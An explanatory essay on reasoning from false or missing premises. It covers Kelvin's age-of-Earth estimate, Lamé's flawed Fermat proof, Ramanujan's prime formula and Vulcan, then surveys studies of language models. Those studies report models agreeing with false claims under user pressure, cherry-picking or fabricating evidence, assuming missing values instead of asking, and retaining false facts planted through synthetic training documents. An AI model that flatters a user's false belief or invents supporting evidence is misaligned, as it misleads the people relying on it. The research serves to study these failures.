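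An intelligence test normally supplies everything a person needs to answer each question, so the closure assumption is true during the test. A high score shows that someone can reason well from the premises provided, but it is much less informative about whether they would notice a missing premise.

Intelligence and rationality still overlap a good deal. Cassario and colleagues cite recent meta-analyses that put the correlation between cognitive ability and cognitive reflection at about 0.5, partly because many reflection questions are simple arithmetic problems that take some ability to solve. Much of the research on news uses the reflection test to measure ability, so it also measures willingness to check an answer. That may be one reason this research gives a more favourable picture of ability than Perkins's study of IQ and one-sided arguments.

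Yilmaz and Ståhl gave American adults reflection questions to measure analytic thinking, and separately asked how important it was to them to base their beliefs on logic and evidence. In the first study, with 470 people, analytic thinkers were more likely to accept established science, but only if they valued being rational. Among conservatives, analytic thinking was associated with more acceptance of the science in those who cared a lot about being rational, and with less acceptance in those who cared little.

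Among conservatives who cared little about being rational, better reasoners were further from the truth, which is a rare result. However, it comes from a subgroup of one study, and a second study with 512 people did not find that valuing rationality made a difference to beliefs about science. Both studies found that analytic thinkers were more sceptical of alternative medicine than other people, especially if they cared about being rational.

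## Historical cases: Kelvin, Lamé, Ramanujan and Le Verrier

Historical cases can show what a very able person builds on one premise over decades, whereas survey participants usually spend a few minutes on each question and lose nothing by getting it wrong. The physicist William Thomson, who became Lord Kelvin in 1892, first wrote about the age of the Earth in 1844 and was still refining his estimate in 1897. The estimate was far too low, and it fell further as he learned more about rocks.

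### Kelvin's cooling Earth

Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as solid rock at one high temperature throughout, and that its surface then cooled quickly and stayed cool. England, Molnar and Richter, in American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007), compare this to moving a hot turkey from the oven to the freezer. The outside cools first, and the chilled layer slowly thickens. After four times as long it is twice as thick, so the temperature rises half as steeply with depth. Anyone who measures how steeply it rises can therefore work out when the cooling began:

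t = T²/(πκG²)

Here T is the starting temperature above that of the surface, G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth, and κ is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how fast a change of temperature spreads through rock. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (Thomson, 1862), Kelvin took 7,000°F for melting rock, a rise of 1°F for every 50 feet of depth, and a diffusivity from measurements on rocks near Edinburgh. In metric units, T is about 3,900 K, G is 0.0365 K/m and κ is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s:

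t = 3,900² / (π × 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.0365²) ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁵ seconds ≈ 96 million years

Kelvin's own figure was 98 million years, and the difference is only rounding. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so his estimate was too low by a factor of about 46.

Kelvin knew his inputs were rough. Temperature rose with depth by 1°F per 110 feet in some places and 1°F per 15 feet in others, and he wrote that "we are very ignorant" of how heat changes the properties of rock. He therefore allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years. But no reasonable change to the inputs would have raised the result to 4.5 billion years. That would have required the Earth to start at about 27,000 degrees, or its temperature to rise by only 5 degrees per kilometre instead of 36. With the best modern values, England and colleagues still get only 24 to 96 million years from Kelvin's method.

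Kelvin went wrong by assuming that the Earth was rigid, that its material had the same properties throughout, and that it had no undiscovered source of energy. He had good arguments for rigidity. Experiments had shown that molten granite and slate shrink by about 20 per cent when they freeze, so a solid crust on a liquid Earth would crack and sink. According to *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, a crust 50 or 100 feet thick could not have lasted many minutes. Studies of the tides had also convinced him that the Earth as a whole is more rigid than glass, and probably than steel.

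Kelvin also considered other sources of heat. He thought slow chemical reactions deep underground were extremely improbable but not impossible. The French mathematician Poisson had suggested that the solar system once passed through a hotter region of space. Kelvin calculated that if this had happened long enough ago to be consistent with human history, the region would have been hot enough to kill every living thing.

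Kelvin's calculations about the Sun made him more confident. The only plausible source of its energy known at the time was the gravitational energy released when its matter fell together, which could have kept it shining at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. The historian Wilson (2007) connects Kelvin's view of energy with his belief in a created universe, in which the original supply runs down and nothing in nature renews it. Kelvin once made an exception for sources of energy "now unknown to us", but only when estimating how long the Sun would go on shining.

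Kelvin's estimate for the Sun was wrong because it left out nuclear fusion, the Sun's actual source of energy. His estimate for the Earth was wrong mainly for another reason, as an engineer later pointed out. The two estimates roughly agreed because their separate errors happened to be of similar size. Kelvin had reason to be encouraged, since agreement between separate calculations is normally much better evidence than agreement among conclusions from a single premise.

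Kelvin's estimate became less accurate as measurements improved. In 1862 he had deliberately assumed a high melting temperature, 3,871°C, to avoid underestimating the Earth's age. In the following decades the physicist Carl Barus found that a typical basalt melts at about 1,200°C. In Kelvin's formula the age is proportional to the square of the temperature, so the lower value reduces the age by a factor of more than ten, to less than 10 million years. Allowing for pressure raises this to about 24 million. In *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life* (1897), Kelvin concluded that the Earth solidified between 20 and 40 million years ago, "probably much nearer 20 than 40".

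The Earth's true age is 11 times the upper limit Kelvin gave in 1862 and more than 100 times the one he gave in 1897. More data made his answer more precise but did not make it correct, as with any misspecified model. The geologist Archibald Geikie complained in *Geological Time* that his colleagues had been willing to accept 100 million years, but physicists had kept reducing the limit.

In the same 1897 address, Kelvin also estimated that an ocean of lava 40 kilometres deep would have frozen in about twelve years, and he described how granite, basalt and the continents could have formed as it froze.

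### Perry's objection

John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, found the flaw in 1894. After failing to persuade Kelvin privately, he published his argument in *Nature* in 1895. He told readers that it was hopeless to look for an error in Kelvin's calculation, and examined its assumptions instead.

In Kelvin's model of the Earth, heat from the deep interior moves too slowly to affect cooling at the surface. After 100 million years, only about the outer 100 kilometres have cooled. Perry supposed instead that heat moves much more easily in the interior than near the surface, for example because the interior is partly fluid and slowly churns. The churning keeps carrying hot material up to the bottom of a thin solid lid, so the temperature gradient in the lid stays steep until the whole interior has cooled.

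A simplified version of Perry's model shows how much difference this makes. Let the lid be 50 kilometres thick, and let everything beneath it start at Kelvin's 3,900 degrees and stay perfectly mixed. At first the temperature in the lid rises by 78 degrees per kilometre. If L is the thickness of the lid and R is the radius of the Earth (6,370 kilometres), the time it takes to fall to the observed 36.5 degrees per kilometre is:

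t = (RL/3κ) × ln(T/GL) ≈ 2.8 billion years × 0.76 ≈ 2.1 billion years

Perry calculated that the Earth could be up to 2 or 3 billion years old, more than 20 times Kelvin's answer. Apart from the lid, his calculation used the same starting temperature, rock and underground measurements as Kelvin's.

Kelvin answered the part of Perry's argument that he could test in a laboratory. Perry had suggested, among other things, that rock may conduct heat better when hot. In his reply, printed in Scientific American as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin cited new experiments in which the conductivity of basalt and marble hardly changed with temperature and that of rock salt, anhydrite and quartz fell. He was right about this, and he also found a mistake in Perry's mathematics. But neither point affects an interior that carries heat by flowing. He ended by quoting the geologist Clarence King,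 who thought the agreement between the estimated ages of the Earth and the Sun put the burden of proof on anyone who argued that the Earth was older.

Perry had tried to make it easier for Kelvin to accept that rock can flow. Kelvin liked to show that a material can be both solid and fluid by placing a layer of shoemaker's wax on water, with corks underneath and bullets on top. The wax seemed solid, but after a year the corks had risen through it and the bullets had sunk to the bottom. Perry conceded that "solid rock is not like cobbler's wax" but pointed out that a thousand million years is a long time and that the forces are great. The tides push on the Earth for hours at a time, so they show only that it is rigid over hours. Kelvin used the idea that a material can be both solid and fluid to explain how light travels, but did not apply it to rock, where he needed it.

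### Why radioactivity was not the main gap

England and colleagues reject the usual explanation of Kelvin's error, which is that he did not know about radioactivity. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found in 1903 that radioactive decay gives off heat, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford soon argued in a lecture that this removed Kelvin's limit on the Earth's age. England and colleagues accept that Kelvin did not know about this heat. To test whether that explains his error, they ask what would have happened if he had included it.

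Accounting for radioactive heat would have changed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age only slightly. Radioactive decay produces about half of the heat that now leaves the Earth, but that heat comes from all of the mantle, the layer of rock 2,900 kilometres thick beneath the crust. In Kelvin's model, only heat from the outer 100 kilometres, about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume, reaches the surface in 100 million years. If the sources are spread evenly, they add 5 per cent of one half, or 2.5 per cent, to the heat flow. Subtracting that from the measured gradient would raise Kelvin's age by about 5 per cent, from 96 to 101 million years. England and colleagues say that a careful calculation using the actual distribution of the sources supports the same conclusion.

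This is a strong argument because it changes one premise at a time. Adding radioactive heat to a rigid Earth barely changes the estimated age, while letting the interior flow, without any radioactivity, raises it to billions of years. Radioactivity did reveal the size of the error, because it gave geologists a way to date rocks.

Few of Perry's contemporaries took up his reasoning. Biologists welcomed his conclusion but admitted they could not follow the argument, and geologists took the conclusion as proof that they need not listen to physicists. Perry admired Kelvin and did not press the point. Well into the twentieth century, opponents of continental drift argued that continents can't move through solid rock. Accepting Perry's idea that the Earth's interior flows would have removed much of that objection.

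### Lamé's proof

Kelvin's error lasted for decades because nobody could look inside the Earth, but in mathematics a single counterexample can refute a premise. On 1 March 1847, the French mathematician Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for two centuries.

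It is enough to prove the theorem for n = 4, which Fermat had done, and for every odd prime n. Lamé's plan was to split xⁿ + yⁿ into n factors using complex numbers:

xⁿ + yⁿ = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) … (x + ζⁿ⁻¹y)

Here ζ is a complex number other than 1 whose nth power is 1. If x, y and z satisfied Fermat's equation, this product would equal zⁿ. Lamé then relied on a fact about whole numbers. If two of them have no common factor and their product is a square, each is a square, as with 4 × 9 = 36, and the same holds for higher powers. If this rule also held for the complex factors, each would be an nth power, and Lamé could derive a contradiction.

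The fact about whole numbers depends on unique factorisation, which means that a number breaks down into primes in only one way. Lamé assumed that his complex numbers had this property too. It was a natural thing to believe, because the numbers a + b√−1, with a and b whole, do have it. But if −5 replaces −1, it fails:

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

None of these four factors can be split further, which we can show by giving every number a + b√−5 the size a² + 5b². Multiplying two numbers multiplies their sizes. The four factors have sizes 4, 9, 6 and 6, so a proper factor of any of them would need a size of 2 or 3. No whole numbers a and b make a² + 5b² equal to 2 or 3. Therefore, 6 has two different factorisations.

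Lamé's next step also fails in this system. The product (2 + √−5)(2 − √−5) is 9, or 3², and the two factors share no divisors except 1 and −1. But neither factor is a square or minus a square, because squaring any a + b√−5 gives an even coefficient of √−5, and the coefficients here are 1 and −1.

Lamé did not use √−5, but many of the number systems he did use also lack unique factorisation. It holds for n = 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 and first fails at 23, so someone checking the premise one prime at a time would have found it true seven times before reaching a counterexample.

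Lamé was sure enough of the proof to announce it in public, and he credited the mathematician Joseph Liouville with the idea behind it. According to MathPages' *Kummer's Objection*, Liouville immediately replied that the idea was not new and that Lamé had no right to assume unique factorisation. The University of Houston says that Lamé and Augustin Cauchy, who was working along similar lines, still kept presenting sketches of their progress to the Academy that spring. About twelve weeks after their race began, Liouville read out a letter from the German mathematician Ernst Kummer, and Lamé saw his mistake at once.

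Kummer wrote in *Extract from a letter from E. E. Kummer to Joseph Liouville*, dated 28 April 1847, that unique factorisation "does not generally hold true" for these numbers and that Lamé's argument had other flaws. He had proved the failure of unique factorisation in a paper three years earlier, but Liouville noted that the paper seemed unknown in France. Liouville had identified the missing premise but could not show that it was false, so Lamé could treat it as a detail to fill in later. Lamé could not treat Kummer's proof that way, because it showed that the premise was false.

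Kummer also had a way to repair unique factorisation, by adding what he called ideal numbers. In the example, three ideal primes P, Q and R are enough:

| Number | Ideal factors |
|---|---|
| 2 | P × P |
| 3 | Q × R |
| 1 + √−5 | P × Q |
| 1 − √−5 | P × R |

Both factorisations of 6 now break down into the same four ideal factors, P × P × Q × R. Lamé's plan still does not work in every case, because a factor may be a power of an ideal number without being a power of an ordinary one. This problem does not arise for the primes Kummer called regular, and he proved Fermat's Last Theorem for all of them. The only primes below 100 that are not regular are 37, 59 and 67.

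Much of Lamé's reasoning was therefore sound. Martin explains in *Number Theory* how unique factorisation, when it holds for a prime, leads to a proof of the theorem for that prime. Lamé's conclusion was also true, but he was wrong to be certain that he had proved it. Andrew Wiles proved it by a very different route in the 1990s.

### Ramanujan's primes

Srinivasa Ramanujan, a self-taught clerk at the Madras Port Trust, had not learned a whole branch of mathematics, whereas Lamé had missed only one result. In January 1913 Ramanujan wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy that he had found an expression for the number of primes below any given number, "the error being negligible".

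Bernhard Riemann had given an exact formula for this in 1859. It has a smooth main part and a long series of corrections, which depend on the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The series has a finite sum only when s is large enough, but Riemann extended the function to complex values of s. Each complex value at which the function equals zero adds a wave to the count of primes. Ramanujan had independently found a close equivalent of the smooth part, but he did not know the theory of complex functions and left out the waves. Hardy, in his obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), described Ramanujan's theory as "what the theory might be if the Zeta-function had no complex zeros". Bruce Berndt, in *Ramanujan's Theory of Prime Numbers*, likewise traces some of the faulty thinking to assuming that all the zeros are real.

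The table compares Riemann's smooth formula, which is very close to Ramanujan's, with the true count.

| Limit | Number of primes below it | Size of the formula's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 | Less than 1 |
| 1 million | 78,498 | 29 |
| 1 billion | 50,847,534 | 79 |
| 1 trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 1,476 |
| 10,000 trillion | 279,238,341,033,925 | 327,052 |

Even in the last row, the error is only about one part in a billion, which is negligible for practical purposes but matters to a theory of primes. At 10,000 trillion, the first pair of complex zeros alone can shift the count by up to about 384,000 in either direction. Hardy concluded that Ramanujan had found the correct main terms by invalid methods, but that none of his formulas were as accurate as he thought.

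Another of his claims is false. Apart from 2, every prime is either one more than a multiple of four (5, 13, 17) or one less (3, 7, 11). Ramanujan told Hardy that primes of the second kind outnumber those of the first by a margin that grows to infinity. The second kind is never outnumbered until 26,861, where the first kind takes the lead by one. In 1914 Hardy's collaborator J. E. Littlewood proved that the lead changes infinitely often, so the margin can't grow as Ramanujan described. Complex zeros of a function related to zeta cause these reversals too.

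When Hardy first objected, Ramanujan replied in *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy* that he did not agree that his formula was wrong, and that any terms he had omitted would be "of a very low order". He had also proposed that Hardy verify his results and, if they agreed with known ones, grant that there might be some truth in the principles behind them. This was a weak test of his formula for primes, because even at ten million its error is only 88 in 664,579. A long table of primes would have seemed to confirm it.

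Ramanujan's methods had worked very well outside the theory of primes. Friends with university training had told him that a certain integral, now called the gamma function, made sense only for positive numbers. He used a law that holds for positive numbers to define the function for negative ones, as trained mathematicians also do. Hardy thought that this kind of freedom was safe in some areas of mathematics but not in the theory of primes. He called the work on primes Ramanujan's "one great failure", but thought it might be more wonderful than any of his successes, because Ramanujan had reached such problems with almost none of the usual tools.

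Riemann conjectured that all the complex zeros of zeta lie on a single line, and Levent Alpöge proved this in November 2026. The result limits how large the error in the prime count can be but does not remove it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how programs checked every step of the 17-million-line proof. The communities separately confirmed that the theorem it proves is the intended one. A proof in this form can't rest on an unproved assumption like Lamé's, because the checker rejects any step that does not follow from the axioms or from something already proved.

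### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers have no such checker for their premises. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice argued that an unseen planet was pulling a known one off course. The argument led to the discovery of Neptune the first time, but the second planet he predicted did not exist.

In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that astronomers had calculated. Their two main premises were Newton's law of gravity and a closure assumption, that the known bodies were the only ones pulling on Uranus. Since the prediction was wrong, at least one premise had to be false. Some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law held so far from the Sun. Le Verrier kept the law, supposed that an unseen planet lay beyond Uranus, and worked out where it had to be. On 23 September 1846, the day Le Verrier's letter giving the position reached Berlin, Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree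 of it.

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and in 1859 Le Verrier showed that it was moving 38 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's law could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the modern figure is 43.) He again kept the law and proposed extra matter, this time a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit.

| | Uranus | Mercury |
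|---|---|---|
| Problem | Strays from its calculated path | Closest point to the Sun moves too fast |
| Premise kept | Newton's law | Newton's law |
| Premise given up | All the bodies that matter are known | All the bodies that matter are known |
| Proposed cause | A planet further out | A planet or small bodies further in |
| Result of searching | Neptune, on the first night | A few sightings that nobody could confirm |
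| Actual cause | Neptune | Newton's law is slightly wrong near the Sun |

The first four rows do not show which argument would succeed. Both inferences were reasonable and the calculations were competent. The arguments differed in which premise happened to be false, and only further observation could show that.

Late in 1859 Le Verrier visited Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor who said he had seen a dark spot cross the face of the Sun. Le Verrier came away convinced that the second planet existed, and it was soon named Vulcan. He kept predicting when it would next cross the Sun, and he still believed in it when he died in 1877. Neptune must have encouraged him. It was fair evidence that an unknown planet can explain a discrepancy, but it was only one case, at the other end of the solar system.

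There were also empirical reasons for doubt. Le Verrier himself recognized that a single planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury should already have been visible during eclipses. The object Lescarbault described was much too light to account for the whole effect.

Albert Einstein supplied the missing premise in 1915. In his general theory of relativity, the closest point of an orbit advances by an extra angle on every revolution:

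extra angle = 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is the average of the planet's greatest and least distances from the Sun, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury the angle is about 0.1035 arcseconds per revolution. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century, which accounts for the whole discrepancy that Vulcan was meant to explain.

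Even Le Verrier's successful prediction of Neptune was partly wrong. He put the planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, with a year of 217 Earth years, while the true figures are about 30 and 165. These errors largely cancelled out in the direction Galle had to look, so the discovery did not confirm everything Le Verrier believed about the planet.

### Cases chosen in hindsight

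People remember these four cases because brilliant people made large errors, so the cases are a poor sample for judging whether brilliance causes errors. If historians wrote only about brilliant scientists, every error in their books would be a brilliant scientist's, even if other scientists were wrong twice as often.

Less celebrated people who worked on the same questions don't seem to have done better. England and colleagues note that geologists' estimates of the Earth's age in Kelvin's time were just as wrong as his, and often more so. When Kelvin asked the geologist Andrew Ramsay in 1867 whether geological history could have lasted 10 billion years, Ramsay said yes and could suggest no limit. According to Nautilus' *The Almost Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, many amateurs who think they have proved the theorem still assume unique factorisation, so people without Lamé's talent make the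 same mistake. The people who exposed the errors, such as Perry, Kummer and Littlewood, were also very able.

The gap was also harder to find than it looks in hindsight. In 1862 Kelvin relied on many assumptions, and most of them were good enough. For example, he treated the Earth's surface as flat and showed that this would hardly affect the answer for a billion years. Telling him to check his premises would not have told him which one to doubt. His method was also generally sound. Geologists now use the same cooling formula for the ocean floor, where it explains the depth of most of the seabed. It fails near the volcanic ridges, where water carries heat away, and in floor older than about 80 or 90 million years, and geologists have learned from both failures.

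A fairer test would start from a list of cases not chosen by outcome, such as every proof announced to the Paris Academy in a given decade, or every body that astronomers proposed to explain an orbit that didn't match predictions. Researchers could then count how many failed and compare the records of stronger and weaker scientists. They would also need to describe each argument before checking whether it had failed, because knowing the result changes which parts of the argument seem weak.

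Even for an error as famous as Kelvin's, the accepted explanation may be mistaken. Rutherford often said that when his 1904 lecture reached the age of the Earth, he saw the elderly Kelvin wake up in the audience and glare at him. He quickly added that Kelvin had set his limit "provided no new source of heat was discovered", and Kelvin beamed. England and colleagues suspect that scientists still blame radioactivity for Kelvin's error partly because Rutherford's story is so good.

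## Experiments on language models given false or missing premises

A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer whatever a user writes. Researchers can ask it thousands of questions and change only the premise, which they can't do with a historical case like Kelvin's. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers can therefore read much of its reasoning, though the steps may not show everything that drives the answer. Some models let users switch the reasoning off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

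### Reasoning switched on and off

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, made this comparison with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five queries that took its truth for granted to different degrees. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile. The neutral query asked the model to verify it. In the others, the user had heard it was true, called it widely accepted, asked for help with an article confirming it, or demanded a report confirming it. A response counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one or stayed neutral on a mixed one.

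Averaged over the five kinds of query, reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Even so, the reasoning models failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims. The table shows how many false claims each model rejected in response to the mildest and the strongest wording. (For GPT-5 Mini, "off" means its minimal setting.)

| Model | Neutral query, reasoning off | Neutral query, reasoning on | Demand for a report, reasoning off | Demand for a report, reasoning on |
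|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73% | 79% | 16% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 75% | 80% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73% | 79% | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79% | 79% | 54% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 85% | 57% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 84% | 45% | 59% |

Stronger wording generally made the models agree more, whether or not the claim was true. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 80 per cent of true claims when the query was neutral and 94 per cent when the user demanded a report. Reasoning made the models reject more false claims, and for most of them the gain was larger on strongly worded queries than on neutral ones. If reasoning mainly helped a model build on whatever the user had assumed, the models should have rejected fewer.

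The figures for articles and reports should be read with some caution, because someone can write a one-sided essay on request without believing it. That explanation is weaker when the user only calls the claim widely accepted and asks for evidence. For those requests, the reasoning models still did not challenge 24 to 37 per cent of false claims, compared with 15 to 21 per cent for neutral queries.

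Reasoning also led to fewer neutral answers, and the responses seemed more confident and persuasive. On mixed claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed neutral 18.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 5 per cent with it. Models that reasoned were therefore more likely to correct a user's false belief, but less likely to hedge when they failed to correct it.

To see how the failures came about, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57 per cent of them, the written reasoning contained some doubt. In 82 per cent of these doubtful cases, the model then made small factual errors while collecting support for the claim and used them in later steps.

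This could easily happen with the Sphinx. A model might correctly recall that the statue faces east, then write that it stands on the east bank of the river. It could add that the Egyptians associated the east with sunrise and rebirth, which is true, and conclude that the east bank was a natural place for a royal monument. Only the step about the river is false, but the true statement after it makes the conclusion look well supported.

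Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that models can backtrack more easily in mathematics, where a wrong step often produces a visible conflict, than when they recall facts. Besides making small errors, models selected or misrepresented evidence to support the claim in 43 per cent of cases. In about 12 per cent they made evidence up, almost always when the user had asked for an article or a report. Because the sample contained only failures, it can't show how often a model makes a small error and then catches it.

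### Differences between models

Models of similar size can respond very differently to a false premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's own device with 110 questions containing false premises, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model confidently answered 69 per cent of them. Among comparable small models, Gemma confidently answered about 26 per cent, Llama 13 per cent and Ministral 7 per cent.

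BullshitBench, a test of nonsensical questions, shows equally large differences. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time until the second half of 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began to object to most of them. The model-comparison site Arena later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91 per cent of the questions, Qwen 3.5 to 78 per cent, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro to 48 per cent each.

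Arena also found that more reasoning did not reliably help and made several families of models less likely to object. This seems to conflict with the results on false claims. A possible explanation is that a model can check a false claim against facts it has learned, but when it reasons about a nonsensical question, it may mostly find ways to make sense of the question.

### Problems with a missing premise

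A problem can also lack a premise it needs. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 1,311 incomplete problems by deleting a premise or the question from ordinary mathematics problems. One asked for a bicycle's speed in inches per second without giving it in any other unit. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 Plus, Claude 3.7, o3-mini and Grok 3 mini.

When a premise was missing and the models were given only the problem, they asked for more information 19 to 34 per cent of the time. When they were also told to ask if they needed to, they did so 44 to 56 per cent of the time. Models that answered anyway usually wrote more reasoning than they did for complete problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about twice as much on the easier set.

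Huang and colleagues could read the reasoning of only two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Plus. In roughly a fifth of the failures with a missing premise, the reasoning mentioned the need to ask, but the model answered anyway. One response included the line "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer" and a draft question, then gave an answer. In about three-quarters of the failures, the model tried to deal with the gap in its reasoning, for example by assuming a value. The one-fifth figure may be too low because the check covered only the first ten steps of longer reasoning.

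Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, saw a similar pattern in small Qwen models, which would write "we need to know" and soon afterwards "let us assume". The researchers blame training that rewards correct answers but not recognising that a problem has none. They therefore trained the models with one reward for asking for a missing premise, which halved with each turn of delay, and another for solving the problem once the premise arrived. Half of the training problems were complete, and asking for information on those carried a penalty, so a model could not do well by always asking.

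The table shows how often the models recognised that a school word problem was incomplete.

| Model | Original model | Told that information may be missing | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 46% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24% | 79% | 85% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 89% | 97% |

In three of the four models, an instruction had most of the effect that training did. These models could already detect many of the gaps but seldom did so unprompted. A simple prompt had a similar effect on the students who read one side of a lawsuit. Training still helped the models solve more problems once they had the missing fact.

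Huang and colleagues also trained a model to ask about missing premises, and found that learning from written reasoning could make it ask about fewer of them. A version of Qwen3-8B that learned only from final answers asked about 78 per cent of missing premises, while one that also learned from the reasoning asked about only 57 per cent. However, the first version solved fewer of the complete problems and more often asked for information it did not need.

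### An invented fact that fits

A missing premise is harder to notice when a usable but unsupported fact fills the gap. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added such facts to school word problems. One problem asked for a total in dollars but gave no prices. When Madiraju added that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that it had no financial information. When Madiraju instead added that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42.

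The next table gives the results for 150 problems of each kind in which the added fact was about a person in the problem. A response could do both, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

| Model | Reported missing information: useless fact | Reported missing information: usable fact | Gave an answer: useless fact | Gave an answer: usable fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
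| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Madiraju concedes that these answers may not be mistakes. A user who writes "given that each costs $3" may be setting a condition, and 42 is then correct. Accepting such a fact is riskier when it comes from a web search or another program. When the models worked from a written passage, they sometimes claimed that the passage contained the invented fact, which is wrong even if the user was setting a condition.

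A second experiment, on Gemma-4-E2B alone, gives clearer evidence of error. Madiraju deleted one number from partly worked solutions or replaced it with a wrong one. When the change came late, the model still reached the correct answer 98 per cent of the time after a deletion but only 35 per cent after a replacement. As with the pupils who got 179 for 207 − 128, nothing forced the model to stop. It could have checked the wrong numbers against the problem, but it flagged them only 34 per cent of the time.

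Telling a model to check a question's premises does not always help. Madiraju instructed Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61 to 39 per cent, and the share of questions with contradictory premises that it correctly rejected fell from 30 to 5 per cent. This tested one instruction on one model, so a better instruction might have worked.

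### Long chains and contradictory premises

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested whether long reasoning fails even when nothing is wrong with the premises. They gave 16 openly available models chains of rules such as "If A then B" and "If B then C", with meaningless names in place of the letters, and asked whether the last item followed from the first.

With 128 steps, 14 of the 16 models were right at least 95 per cent of the time. If errors at each step were independent, a score of 95 per cent would mean about one error in 2,500 steps. Length alone is therefore a poor explanation for the failures described so far, although following a listed rule is much easier than recalling a fact about the world.

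Islam and colleagues then gave the models a five-step chain and a statement that contradicted one of the intermediate steps. The expected response was "Indeterminate". The seven models tuned to answer directly almost never gave it, and usually followed the chain and answered "True". The nine reasoning models gave it 8 to 73 per cent of the time. Some of the low scores may come from the choice of label, because the instructions didn't tell the models to use "Indeterminate" for a contradiction, and "True" does follow in classical logic, where contradictory premises entail every conclusion. The researchers did not test the most advanced models.

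### False facts that a model has learned

A false statement in a question affects one conversation, but a false belief held for years may affect much of what a person does. The nearest equivalent for a model is a false fact learned in training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models such facts, including that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, they usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated it as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

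To measure how widely the model applied the false fact, the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. False facts learned this way often influenced such answers, and a false law of gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. However, the generated documents could state some of a fact's implications, so the model may have read some of these implications rather than worked them out.

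When the false fact was stated only in the prompt, the model used it in similar tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. After training on the fact, the model usually kept it, even when the researchers said it had learned something false or another model argued against it for four turns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to treat facts in its prompt as true. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still abandoned the facts in longer arguments.

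Training instilled the most implausible false claims less firmly. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this rule to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues tried four ways of making another model, Qwen3-32B, reason longer, and none consistently reduced its reliance on the false facts it had been trained on. One response described 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F as the answer. The researchers also found that the training worked at least as well on larger models. This fits the idea that more capable learners extend errors further, but a larger model may just learn more from any document, true or false.

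### Early mistakes in newer models

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including several released in late 2026, on 125 spatial puzzles in a web browser. The models had to click and drag to solve problems such as predicting where a falling block would land. People solved 94 per cent of the puzzles, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74 per cent. The puzzles did not give the models a false premise, so any mistaken starting point was their own, usually a misreading of the screen.

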